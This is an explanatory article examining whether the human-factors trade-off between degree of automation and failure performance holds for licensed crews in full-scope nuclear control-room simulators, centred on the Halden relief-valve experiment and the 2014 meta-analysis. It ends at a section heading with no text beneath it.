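# Whether the degree-of-automation trade-off appears in realistic nuclear control-room simulations

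## The predicted trade-off and how it was established

Control-room crews in a nuclear power plant monitor the plant on instruments and screens and operate it largely by following written procedures. One of their jobs is to test the pressure relief system, a set of valves that open when pressure in the plant climbs too high. A crew can run the test by hand, reading each step and operating each valve, or it can use a computerized procedure system, software that displays the procedure and, in its more automated versions, carries out steps itself. Suppose this software has worked well for a long time and then, during one test, moves on to the next step without showing that a valve has stayed open. Will a crew that has left the valves to the software notice the problem later, and handle it worse, than a crew that has been operating them itself?

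Many researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, expect the degree-of-automation trade-off to appear in realistic nuclear control-room simulations. They predict that automating more of a task improves performance while the automation works but makes it worse when the automation fails. Most of the evidence comes from students doing simplified tasks in laboratories, and researchers disagree about whether the prediction also holds for licensed crews in a realistic control room.

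### Degree of automation

A machine can take on more of a task by working with less human involvement at a given stage or by taking over later stages. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In the relief-valve test, software might collect the valve signals on one screen, conclude from them that a valve has stuck open, recommend a way to isolate it, or isolate it without being asked. Researchers call the machine's share of the work within a stage the level of automation. When choosing an action, for instance, a low-level system lists several options, while a high-level one picks an option and acts on it unless the operator objects.

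Degree of automation (DOA) combines stage and level in one scale. A higher level at the same stage counts as more automation, and so does a later stage at the same level. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, illustrate this with alarms. An alarm that names the specific problem has a higher DOA than one that only signals that something is wrong, but a lower DOA than a system that also advises what to do. The scale ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, and it cannot rank some pairs, such as a system that takes over diagnosis completely and one that gives a little help with choosing the action.

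Researchers compare degrees of automation on two measures. Routine performance is how well the operator and machine perform together while the automation works as intended. Failure performance is how well operators detect and handle situations where the automation fails or is inadequate.

### Why automation might leave operators worse off when it fails

The classic statement of the problem came from process control, the branch of engineering that includes power plants. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong, both of which people are poorly placed to do.

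Monitoring is hard because little happens. Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a quiet source of information for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails.

Taking over is hard partly because the operator has lost track of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no such time and must decide with very little information. Skill is also a problem. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas beginners repeatedly overshoot and correct. Skills fade without use, so years of monitoring can leave an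 expert performing more like a beginner. The need to take over also tends to arise when the plant is behaving strangely and calls for more skill than usual.

Later researchers centered their explanation on operators losing track of the system, which they described as a loss of situation awareness (SA). SA is an operator's understanding of what is happening in the system, what it means and what will happen next. In the valve test, an operator with good SA knows that the valve is open, that the open valve explains the falling pressure, and that the pressure will soon reach a limit. An operator who has lost touch with a process because a machine is running it is "out of the loop".

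Endsley and Kiris tested the idea in 1995 by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. When the expert system failed, participants took longer to make decisions, and this slowdown was associated with low situation awareness (SA). Participants who kept more control over the task lost less SA. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it. This differs from inattention, since a person can watch a screen and still not process what is on it.

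More broadly, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a review of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance. This association doesn't show how much of a poor response to a failure comes from low SA and how much from rusty skills or slow detection.

### Four predictions

Wickens and colleagues named the trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. It consists of four predictions about what happens as DOA increases:

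- Routine performance improves.
- Failure performance gets worse.
- Workload falls.
- Situation awareness declines.

The prediction about workload is close to true by definition, since a machine that does more leaves less for the operator to do. It can still fail if setting up and checking the automation is hard work. The other links are less certain. On the usual account, operators turn their freed attention to other tasks, so they know less about the automated one and therefore respond badly when the automation fails. But a crew could also use that attention to follow the plant more closely, so that its situation awareness rises as its workload falls. A study can therefore confirm some of the four predictions and contradict others.

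The shape of the decline in failure performance matters a great deal to a designer. If failure performance stays flat up to a high DOA and only then drops, the designer can automate up to that point without making it worse. If it falls steadily, every gain in routine performance brings some loss in failure performance.

### The studies behind the prediction

Some experiments had found the trade-off, some had not, and some had suggested that a medium DOA was best. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 studies. They had searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onward and asked colleagues for unpublished reports.

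Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later wrote in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020) that, to be included in the 2014 analysis, a study had to vary a task's degree of automation and measure performance on that task. It also had to measure either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before one. The rule in the 2014 article itself was looser. One relevant measure was enough, and two of the 18 studies supplied no figure for routine performance.

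Most of the 18 were laboratory experiments in which participants handled several tasks at once, as Jamieson and Skraaning observed in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018). Many such experiments use a microworld, a simplified computer task that imitates some features of real work and that people can learn in hours. A full-scope simulator models a whole plant and its control room so that crews can work as they would on shift, but it is expensive to use and needs trained crews. Convenience is a large part of a microworld's appeal. Idaho National Laboratory's *RISA HUNTER3 User Guide* (2024) describes the Rancor Microworld, a simplified nuclear simulator whose developers wanted to collect data on human performance more readily than full-scope training simulators allowed.

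One microworld study in the meta-analysis is the first experiment that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012. The participants were 56 engineering students with no experience of the task. Each supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits. From time to time something broke, such as a valve that leaked or stuck open. The student had to work out the cause and order the right repair, then control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. Meanwhile, the student had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

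One group did all this unaided. A second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, a third group's aid also listed the actions to take, and a fourth group's aid carried them out once the student had confirmed the plan. With automated help, students handled faults better and reported less workload. When they had to return to manual work, the group with the most automated aid had problems. Manzey and colleagues also found that students checked the aids too little and followed them too readily, but this happened at every DOA and did not increase with it.

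### How the meta-analysis turned results into ranks

A conventional meta-analysis averages effect sizes, which measure how large a difference each study found. Few of the original articles reported them, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks instead.

They first ranked each study's conditions by DOA, with manual work at 0, the least automated condition at 1, and so on. They then ranked the same conditions by result, separately for each type of outcome. Two conditions received different ranks only if the study found a statistically significant difference between them. By the usual convention this means p < .05, meaning that a difference that large would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no real effect. Conditions that did not differ significantly tied and shared the average of the ranks they would have filled.

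The last step was to correlate the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. It runs from −1, when the rankings are in opposite order, to +1, when they agree completely. To compute it, one takes every possible pair of conditions and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. With C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite order,

tau = (C − D) / √(A × B)

where A is the number of pairs that do not tie on DOA and B is the number that do not tie on the outcome.

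In a study with three degrees of automation, people might perform significantly worse at the lowest degree than at the other two, and about equally well at those two. The DOA ranks are 1, 2 and 3, and the outcome ranks, counting upward from the worst, are 1, 2.5 and 2.5. Of the three pairs, low–medium and low–high are in the same order on both rankings, while medium–high ties on the outcome and adds nothing to C or D. So C − D is 2, A is 3 and B is 2, and tau is 2 divided by the square root of 6, or 0.816. If people had instead performed best at the lowest degree, the direction the lumberjack effect predicts after a failure, and equally well at the other two, tau would be −0.816.

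If the experimenters had tested only a third as many people and obtained the same average scores, both differences might have failed to reach significance. All three conditions would then tie, and C − D would be 0. The formula for tau would strictly give zero divided by zero, but the meta-analysis counts such a study as showing no relationship, with a tau of 0. A large, precise experiment that found no effect would receive the same score. Small studies therefore tend to pull the average toward zero whether or not the effect exists, and Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that their coding might have understated the trends.

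The coding also discards the size of an effect. A small but significant difference counts as much as a large one. In a study with two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1, so a score of 1 may reflect a single modest difference. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that rankings made this way can support conclusions about the effects of DOA.

### What the meta-analysis found

Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each outcome, weighting every study equally regardless of sample size. They then checked whether each average differed from zero in the predicted direction.

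| Outcome as DOA increases | Studies | Results of individual studies | Average tau | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 12 better, 3 no difference, 1 worse | +0.51 | < .001 |
| Failure performance | 9 | 5 worse, 3 at or near zero, 1 better | −0.34 | .03 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | 6 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher | −0.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 5 lower, 4 no difference, 2 higher | −0.29 | .049 |

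All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts. The benefit for routine performance is clear, but the evidence for harm to failure performance and situation awareness is statistically weaker and comes from fewer studies. The tests were one-tailed, so they considered only effects in the predicted direction, which is defensible when researchers have a firm prediction beforehand. Two-tailed tests, which consider effects in either direction, would double the p-values to about .06 for failure performance and .10 for situation awareness, both above the conventional threshold of .05.

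Onnasch and colleagues regarded the trade-off as confirmed, though they urged caution about SA because of low statistical power (the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists). A second kind of evidence on workload came from eight studies that measured how well people did on an additional task while the automation worked. Three found that performance on that task improved with higher DOA, and five found no difference.

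These numbers come from broad categories. Failure performance means how well people did a task by hand after the automation failed completely. The researchers' SA category combined direct tests and questionnaires with indirect signs, such as following an aid's wrong advice or missing a problem that the aid had not reported. A participant who accepted a false diagnosis therefore counted as having lost SA. Many people would call the same mistake poor performance during an automation failure, so the evidence that SA declines is partly evidence about how people behave when automation is wrong.

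In six of the studies in the article, the less automated condition helped people understand the situation and the more automated one also helped them choose what to do. For this step up in automation, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for failure performance. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to a failure once a machine takes over the choice of action. They recommended keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a return to manual work is a serious concern. The explanation is plausible, because someone who has to pick an action must first think about the state of the system. But only two of the six studies have a score for failure performance in the article's table (−0.82 and −1), and both were run by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, so the support for a general design rule is thin.

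Fourteen of the 18 studies tested students, and only three of the others tested people with relevant expertise. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the trade-off, but with so few studies of non-students they had little chance of detecting a difference. In 2020 Wickens and colleagues themselves called the lack of real operators in complex settings an obvious drawback of the analysis. By then Jamieson and Skraaning had tested the predictions about failure performance, workload and SA, but not the one about routine performance, on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator at Halden, Norway. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), they disputed that the results of the meta-analysis extend to work of that kind.

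## The Halden experiment with licensed control-room crews

In 2002, researchers at Halden had eight licensed crews test the pressure relief system of a simulated nuclear plant, and arranged for one of its valves to stick open. Each crew ran the test four times, with a different degree of procedure automation each time. Jamieson and Skraaning later reanalyzed the data as a test of the lumberjack effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they reported that more automation did not make crews significantly worse at handling the fault, and that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what that effect predicts.

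### The simulator

According to Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), professional crews at its Halden laboratory operate a simulated plant from a control room while experimenters in a gallery control the scenario, watch the crew and evaluate its performance. The 2002 experiment used HAMBO, a simulator of a Swedish boiling-water reactor. In this type of reactor, water boils inside the reactor vessel, and the steam goes directly to the turbine that drives the generator.

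A later version of the model contained about 1,700 valves and 160 pumps and fans, and sent more than 9,000 signals to the operators' screens. The students in Manzey and colleagues' microworld looked after only five quantities in a space capsule. A Halden crew testing relief valves also had to watch the rest of a power plant, where a fault in one part could disturb readings in several others.

### Old data and a newer question

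The experiment was the second of two on procedure automation. The first used a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Most of the participants were engineers, and they worked alone and did not have to use the procedure software. The HAMBO experiment came closer to real operation because it used licensed operators working in crews.

Other Halden researchers led the original work. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at IFE, returned to it many years later. Their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list it among four older automation studies that they reanalyzed to check the earlier results, extract new ones and look for a pattern across the set.

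*Human Factors* published Jamieson and Skraaning's article on the experiment online in July 2019 and in print in June 2020, so some writers date it to 2019 and others to 2020. The June 2020 issue also included the critique by Wickens and colleagues and a reply, *The Harder They Fall?*, in which Jamieson and Skraaning maintained their skeptical conclusions.

As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, the experiment was not planned as a test of the lumberjack effect. It took place before Wickens and others introduced the combined DOA scale in 2010 and before the meta-analysis of 2014. The people who designed the scenarios and collected the data therefore cannot have biased them against the lumberjack model, but they also had no reason to collect everything that a test of it needs. Jamieson and Skraaning had to work with the measures available.

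### Four degrees of procedure automation

The crews used a computerized procedure system called COPMA. In one condition they carried out the procedure manually, and in the other three the software provided successively higher degrees of automation.

To rank the experimental conditions, Jamieson and Skraaning profiled what the software did in each, using two schemes. One was the four-stage division of tasks by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The other was a list of capabilities from a 2011 standard on computerized procedure systems by the IEEE, an engineering association. Some of these systems read plant data and check whether the requirements for a step are met, and the most capable can carry out a series of steps once an operator tells them to.

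In the valve test, the software's tasks included sending the reset signal that should have closed the relief valves after they opened. The software followed its instructions correctly, but one valve stayed open, so the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step and the software could not continue. The crew had to work out why the procedure had stopped and what to do about the valve. One of the main points of dispute was whether such an event is a failure of the automation or only of the valve.

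The four conditions differed in how much of a written procedure the software handled. The reactor's many automatic controllers and protection systems worked the same way in all four, so even a crew in the manual condition was operating a highly automated plant.

### The scenario

A relief valve releases steam when the pressure is too high and should close once the pressure has fallen. In the simulated plant, each relief valve had a small pilot valve that controlled it and a block valve coupled to it. If a relief valve stuck open, the operators could stop the flow by closing its block valve. The experimenters were looking for this same remedy in every scenario.

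Each scenario had three phases.

1. **The periodic test.** For about 30 minutes the crew worked through a routine test of the pressure relief system. This meant opening and closing 16 pilot valves and then checking that every relief valve had closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve open. The main purpose of this phase was to give the crew a chance to notice the fault, and the correct response was to close the block valve.
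2. **The disturbance.** Something then went wrong elsewhere in the plant, and the relief system had to help keep the plant in a safe state. With a relief valve stuck open, steam would keep escaping, the temperature would drop rapidly and the reactor would lose coolant. Ideally the crew would close the block valve quickly.
3. **The reactor trip.** Finally the reactor shut down automatically. The shutdown set off the relief system once more and exposed the stuck valve again. The crew should again have closed the block valve as soon as possible.

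The experimenters wrote four variants of this scenario with the help of experts on plant operation, so that no crew would meet exactly the same events twice. A different relief valve stuck in each one, and the disturbance in the second phase also differed:

- an electrical fault closed the turbine bypass valve, which normally lets steam go around the turbine;
- a leak led to isolation of the steam lines, the pipes that carry steam away from the reactor;
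- a leak occurred in the turbine hall;
- a cooling pump for the condenser, which turns used steam back into water, stopped working.

All four disturbances affect the part of the plant that normally takes steam from the reactor and uses or condenses it. If the steam cannot leave by that route, pressure builds and the relief valves have to open. The stuck valve was therefore connected to the larger problem the crew was trying to solve, but it was easy to overlook among the other events. A crew dealing with a failed condenser pump might see the temperature fall and attribute it to the pump.

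This makes the task quite unlike the failures in many laboratory studies, where a decision aid stops working or gives a wrong answer and the participant takes over the same task by hand. The Halden crews had several chances over a long period to discover one fault while they were following procedures and diagnosing other problems. This is more realistic, but it also makes a poor result harder to trace to the automation, since a slow crew could have lost track of the relief system or sensibly dealt with something else first.

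### How the experiment compared the four conditions

Every crew worked in all four conditions (a repeated-measures design). The experimenters randomly assigned the four scenario variants to the four degrees of automation, so one crew might face the condenser problem in the manual condition and the turbine-hall leak at the highest degree, while another faced the reverse.

This repeated-measures design compares each crew with itself, which removes stable differences between crews. Some crews are faster or better organized than others, and otherwise, with only eight crews, such differences could easily hide the effect of automation.

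Each crew met a stuck relief valve four times, so after the first scenario an alert crew might expect another one and go straight to the block valve. If all the crews had learned to do this, they would all have scored close to the maximum in the later scenarios, whatever the degree of automation, and the experiment could not have shown much about automation. Jamieson and Skraaning say that this did not happen. Some crews found the block-valve solution, some tried less productive approaches and some never solved the scenario. Crews also differed in when they first used the block valve and in whether they used it again in later variants. This left plenty of variation that automation could explain, although crews may still have learned something from one scenario to the next.

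Random ordering evens out such learning only on average. With eight crews, one degree of automation could by chance have come last more often than another and so benefited more from practice. A Latin square, which puts every condition in every position equally often, would have prevented this by placing each degree of automation first, second, third and last for exactly two crews each. Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such a method would have been good practice, but note that it has drawbacks and that randomization meets the assumptions of their statistical test.

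The variants create a similar problem. If one disturbance was harder than another, the difference added random variation to the comparison between degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning raised this objection in their slides and answered that other experiments in the same laboratory had used very similar methods and had detected the effects the experimenters anticipated. This is a reasonable defense of the laboratory's methods in general, but those effects may have been larger than the ones at issue here.

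The sample size differs between measures. The experiment had eight crews of three, or 24 operators. Response time and task performance were measured for each crew as a whole, so each condition has eight values. The questionnaires went to individual operators, and the published statistics imply that 22 of them entered the analysis. In a repeated-measures test with four conditions, the error degrees of freedom (the second number in the parentheses after F) equal 3 × (n − 1), where n is the number of participants. Jamieson and Skraaning report 63, which gives n = 22. Presumably two operators' answers were missing or unusable.

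### What the researchers measured

The reanalysis used six measures. Two concern how well the crew dealt with the situation:

- **Response time**, or how quickly the crew responded to the fault.
- **Task performance**, which the researchers scored with the Operator Performance Assessment System (OPAS), a Halden method that relies on experts' judgment of what a crew should do in a given scenario.

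The other four came from the operators themselves:

- **Situation awareness**, from the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ). After a scenario, operators rated how important each of eight process parameters had been to the way events developed, on a scale from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Experts had decided beforehand which parameters mattered. The researchers reduced each answer to agreement or disagreement with the experts, so an operator who agreed with them more often received a higher score.
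- **Workload**, as the operators experienced it.
- **Cooperation with the automation**, or how well the operators thought that they and the software had worked together.
- **Out-of-the-loop difficulty**, or how much trouble they had with carrying out the procedure. A higher score on this scale means less trouble.

IPAQ fairly clearly measures whether operators, looking back, picked out the same parameters as the experts. Critics doubt that it also measures the kind of awareness that helps an operator respond to a failure.

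The experiment did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off. Every scenario contained a stuck valve, so the researchers could not compare how quickly and accurately crews completed a valve test in which every valve closed properly. Without that comparison, a finding that higher DOA made no difference to how crews handled the fault would be ambiguous. If higher DOA had made routine tests faster, a designer could conclude that the automation brought a benefit without visibly affecting how crews handled faults. If it had made no difference to routine tests either, the more likely conclusion would be that the four versions of the software were too similar to affect performance at all.

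It is also unclear whether the performance results describe routine performance or failure performance. A summary table in the 2018 slides lists them under routine performance and leaves the column for performance after a return to manual work empty. In the article, Jamieson and Skraaning treated them as failure performance and stated that they had not measured routine performance. Both classifications have some logic, since the valve had failed while the software was working as designed.

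### Performance and workload

The lumberjack effect predicts that crews with more automation would deal with the valve more slowly and handle the scenario less well. DOA had no statistically significant effect on response time or OPAS scores, but with eight values per condition, only a fairly large difference would have been significant. Jamieson and Skraaning later added two more scenarios from the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect.

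Workload did not change significantly either. This is surprising, because a fall in workload is the least controversial of the four predictions. One possible reason is that the valve test was only the first part of the scenario. The disturbance and reactor trip that followed were demanding at any DOA and may have dominated the operators' impressions. Another is that supervising unfamiliar software also takes effort. The prediction also concerns workload during normal operation, and none of these scenarios was entirely normal.

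### Situation awareness

IPAQ scores rose as the degree of automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning emphasized this result most because it contradicts the lumberjack effect, whereas the performance results only fail to support it. The result is easy to misread because the published figures come from two different statistical tests.

The overall test for any difference among the average scores in the four conditions gave F(3,63) = 2.68. F compares the variation between conditions with the random variation left after removing stable differences between operators, and it should be near 1 if automation made no difference. For a test of this size, F has to reach about 2.75 to be significant at the conventional 5 percent level. The p-value is reported as .05 in the slides, but the unrounded value is slightly higher, so the result just misses the threshold.

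Next to this result, the slides report an effect size of 0.30. The measure is partial eta squared, the share of variation that the conditions account for once stable differences between operators are out of the way. One can calculate it from F and its two degrees of freedom:

partial eta squared = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

For situation awareness, this gives

(2.68 × 3) / (2.68 × 3 + 63) = 8.04 / 71.04 = 0.11

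which is little more than a third of the reported figure. The same formula reproduces the effect sizes that Jamieson and Skraaning give for their other two significant results, so the formula is not the problem.

The 0.30 comes from a different test, a linear contrast, which tests more narrowly whether scores climb steadily from the lowest DOA to the highest. The contrast multiplies each operator's scores in the four conditions, from lowest DOA to highest, by −3, −1, 1 and 3 and adds up the results. The total is positive if the operator's scores rise and negative if they fall. The test then checks whether the average total differs from zero. Jamieson and Skraaning have described the finding as a linear effect with p = .01 that accounts for 30 percent of the variation in IPAQ scores. These figures are consistent with each other, since a linear contrast with 22 operators has 1 and 21 degrees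 of freedom, and an effect size of 0.30 then corresponds to an F of 9, because 9 / (9 + 21) = 0.30. The resulting p-value is about .007, which rounds to .01.

A linear contrast is sensible here because the lumberjack effect predicts a steady trend, and a test for a trend is more sensitive to it than a test for any difference. However, the contrast treats the four degrees of automation as equally spaced, while the DOA scale only ranks them. The 30 percent refers to the variation relevant to the trend, so it is not directly comparable with effect sizes from overall tests.

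| Measure | Change as DOA increased | F(3,63) | Effect size in the slides | Effect size calculated from F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness (IPAQ) | Higher | 2.68 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Cooperation with the automation | Worse | 14.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Out-of-the-loop difficulty | Worse | 5.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

On a like-for-like comparison, then, the rise in situation awareness is the weakest of the three effects. The tests for all three also treat the 22 operators as independent, although they worked in eight crews. Crew members who sat through the same scenario, talked to each other and solved or failed to solve the same problem are likely to give similar answers, and an analysis that doesn't allow for this will overstate the certainty of the results. This probably matters little for the cooperation ratings, where the effect is large, but it could matter a good deal for situation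 awareness, where the result is already close to the threshold.

Even so, the data don't support the prediction that situation awareness falls, because they show a weak rise. Anyone defending the prediction would have to argue that IPAQ measured the wrong thing or that chance hid a true decline.

### What the operators reported

As the degree of automation increased, operators rated their cooperation with the automation as worse and reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty. Both effects are statistically significant. The slides give a p-value of .01 for the cooperation ratings, but an F of 14.69 with these degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value far below .001.

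According to IPAQ, operators with more automation had a somewhat better idea of which parameters mattered, but they reported more trouble keeping up with the procedure. Both can be true, since the software may have freed them to watch the plant while making its own actions harder to follow. In that case, they would have known more about the reactor and less about the procedure, and a single score for situation awareness would not show the difference.

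The ratings are also evidence that the four conditions were really different, because operators clearly noticed differences between the versions of the software. If they had not, the lack of an effect on performance would mean very little. However, the problems operators experienced did not lead to a significant difference in how quickly or how well the crews dealt with the valve.

Wickens and colleagues regard the out-of-the-loop ratings as support for the lumberjack effect, because operators were rating the very problem the model describes. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the model makes no prediction about how operators feel about automation, and that the ratings could reflect unfamiliar software or a dislike of automation. The table below therefore omits these ratings and compares the results only with the four formal predictions.

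| Prediction as DOA increases | Measure in the Halden experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance improves | None | Not tested |
| Failure performance gets worse | Response time and OPAS score | No significant effect on either |
| Workload falls | Operators' ratings | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness declines | IPAQ | Rose: significant linear trend (p = .01), with the overall test just short of significance |

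## The case that the trade-off does not extend to complex work

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted the trade-off before they published the Halden results, and their case doesn't rest on that experiment alone. They presented their case in 2018, in an exchange with the engineer David Kaber about models, such as the lumberjack model, that predict how people will perform at each level of automation.

### The exchange with Kaber

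Kaber had helped develop a well-known list of levels of automation but had come to doubt how well such models work. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he was concerned that experiments on these levels gave inconsistent results. He thought researchers should spend less time on constrained, artificial situations and more on the problems designers face. He also suspected that models based on how people process information do not describe what operators of complex systems do. If researchers could not connect the theory to observed performance, he wrote, it would matter little for design.

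Kaber nevertheless wanted to keep the models until the field had a replacement, because he considered them handy and the best that human factors researchers can offer designers. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) summarized his proposal that researchers describe how people respond to various levels of automation and use those descriptions to build more detailed design frameworks. Christopher Wickens defended the models in the same exchange. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying the trade-off model in some respects and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

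Jamieson and Skraaning rejected both of Kaber's reasons. They questioned how handy a model can be if it predicts poorly, and whether anyone should encourage its use in safety-critical design. They said that keeping a model because it has no replacement is a false argument that hinders the search for one. They argued that researchers should be willing to consider rejecting a theory the evidence doesn't support, even when they have nothing to put in its place.

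Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that more detail would help, because a more detailed model needs more data. They cited H. E. Price, who warned in 1985 that methods for dividing work between people and machines assumed designers would have large amounts of data on human performance, calibrated to the specific conditions of each new design. Price wrote that such data did not exist and probably never would. Jamieson and Skraaning thought he had been right, and that the underlying problem might be faulty concepts more than missing facts. Kaber had remarked that this kind of modeling was still in its infancy, and they replied that it had been so for 65 years.

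The model's critics are right that the lack of a better theory does not make it true. But designers have to decide how much to automate either way, and without a model they will probably rely on intuition or on what the last plant did. Neither side of the exchange offered evidence on the practical question of whether designers do better with the model than without it.

### From simple work to complex work

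Jamieson and Skraaning do not say that the model fails everywhere. They accept that the 2014 meta-analysis supports using it to make valid and useful predictions about simple work environments. Their objection is to applying those predictions to complex work, and one can set out the argument in four steps:

1. The lumberjack model makes general predictions about what happens to human performance as DOA rises.
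2. Most of the evidence for these predictions comes from students doing laboratory tasks that they learned in a few hours.
3. Complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so a result from simple work may not hold in complex work.
4. Anyone who extends the predictions to complex work therefore has the burden of showing that they hold there.

How general the model is determines what counts as evidence against it. If it predicted harm only under certain conditions, such as when operators are busy with other tasks, an experiment without those conditions could not contradict it. Jamieson and Skraaning read the model as making universal predictions and pointed out that the meta-analysis included no caution about applying its findings to complex work. Endsley answered that the effect is probabilistic, so its absence from a few studies does not refute it.

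Neither side disputes that most of the studies relied on students, and the few exceptions provide less evidence about experts than one might expect. In one, as Jamieson and Skraaning noted, the participants were military personnel working outside their specialty. In another, they were active-duty personnel whose expertise only partly overlapped with a hypothetical future task.

Jamieson and Skraaning drew on two earlier writers to distinguish simple systems from complex ones. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in size. In his view, their behavior emerges from interactions among their parts, which makes it essentially unpredictable. The engineer William Rouse doubted in 1988 that researchers could in practice use experimental data to deduce how people would perform in any reasonably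 complex system.

The claim that complex work is unpredictable is the weakest step in this argument if taken literally. The lumberjack model predicts an average tendency across many operators and failures, not how a particular plant will behave during a particular disturbance. Averages can be regular even when single events are not, which is why insurers can estimate how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones. If complex work were unpredictable in every respect, we could also learn little about the next plant from results in the Halden simulator.

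The argument works with a weaker version of the step, which is easier to defend. Unlike a student in a microworld, a licensed crew has years of training, written procedures, colleagues who check each other's work and many other sources of information about the plant. Any of these might protect the crew when the software fails. But some features of complex work might also make the trade-off worse, since a crew facing several faults has less time to notice that the software has stopped. Without tests, nobody can know which influences are stronger.

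The conclusion about the burden of proof does not depend on the Halden experiment. Showing that the experiment has many faults would not provide evidence that the predictions hold in control rooms. The burden-of-proof argument is therefore the most robust part of Jamieson and Skraaning's case, but it can show only that a prediction lacks support, not that it is false.

### Learning from realistic simulation

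Jamieson and Skraaning prefer to work inductively. They build prototypes, run experiments in realistic settings and look for design principles in the results, rather than deducing from a general model what should happen in a control room. They attribute this view to twenty years of simulator studies on complex process control, in which human factors models had been of little use for predicting performance.

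Realistic work raises design questions that a scale of automation leaves out. While developing ideas for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and Skraaning had to ask whether a crew should deal with many automated agents, each responsible for a component or subsystem, or with a single agent that coordinates the rest. They also had to ask whether one operator should communicate with the automation privately or the whole crew should be able to follow the exchange. They found no useful guidance on these questions in research on levels of automation. Two designs could have the same degree of automation but differ on both points, and either difference might affect how soon a crew notices a failure.

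The inductive approach has its own problem with generalization. Full-scope experiments are expensive, so they tend to involve few crews, one simulator and one version of the software. To apply a finding to a different plant, a designer needs some idea of which features of the experiment produced it, and that idea is already a simple theory. Induction can show where a general model is wrong, but designers will still want some general statements.

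### Can one scale rank a real plant?

Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether "more automated" has a clear meaning in a plant. Their 2018 slides illustrate the difficulty with a 1998 experiment run on NORS, another Halden simulator. The original researchers believed that the level of automation and the work are so closely linked in real life that separating them would create artificial results. They therefore varied the two together by writing six realistic scenarios, which two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified by level of automation.

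When Jamieson and Skraaning returned to the data, they tried to check these classifications against what the automation had done. The simulated plant contained five kinds of automatic device:

- interlocks, which block certain actions in safety-critical situations;
- controllers, which regulate quantities such as power, temperature and pressure;
- limitations, which keep the plant within its set operating values;
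- protections, which do the same for safety-critical values;
- programs, which switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence.

For each scenario they had data on how many devices took part, how long the devices were active, and how much work operators did manually in place of the automation. They combined these figures into various indexes. One added up the activities of the controllers, protections and programs and subtracted the manual replacements. Another used durations, and others ignored the manual work or treated each kind of device separately. None of the indexes matched the experts' classification, and one could justify almost any ranking of the scenarios by choosing among them.

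Two measures of the degree of automation can rank the same scenarios differently, and nothing about the plant determines which measure is right. Suppose that in one scenario a single controller regulates the water level for 40 minutes, and in another six protections each act for 10 seconds. The second scenario is more automated if one counts devices, but the first is more automated if one adds up the time they operate.

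This result is less damaging to the lumberjack model than Jamieson and Skraaning's reading of it suggests. Under that reading, which they called pessimistic, the level of automation may be an abstraction with no root in reality. But researchers use the DOA scale to compare versions of a system that do the same task, and they do not claim to rank whole scenarios by counting active devices. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves ranked four versions of a procedure system to test the model at Halden. A designer can use the scale to choose between such versions, but probably not to measure how automated an entire plant is. Researchers could use a separate scale for each stage or function, but Jamieson and Skraaning warn that this might lead them to describe unique cases instead of making general predictions.

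### What practitioners report

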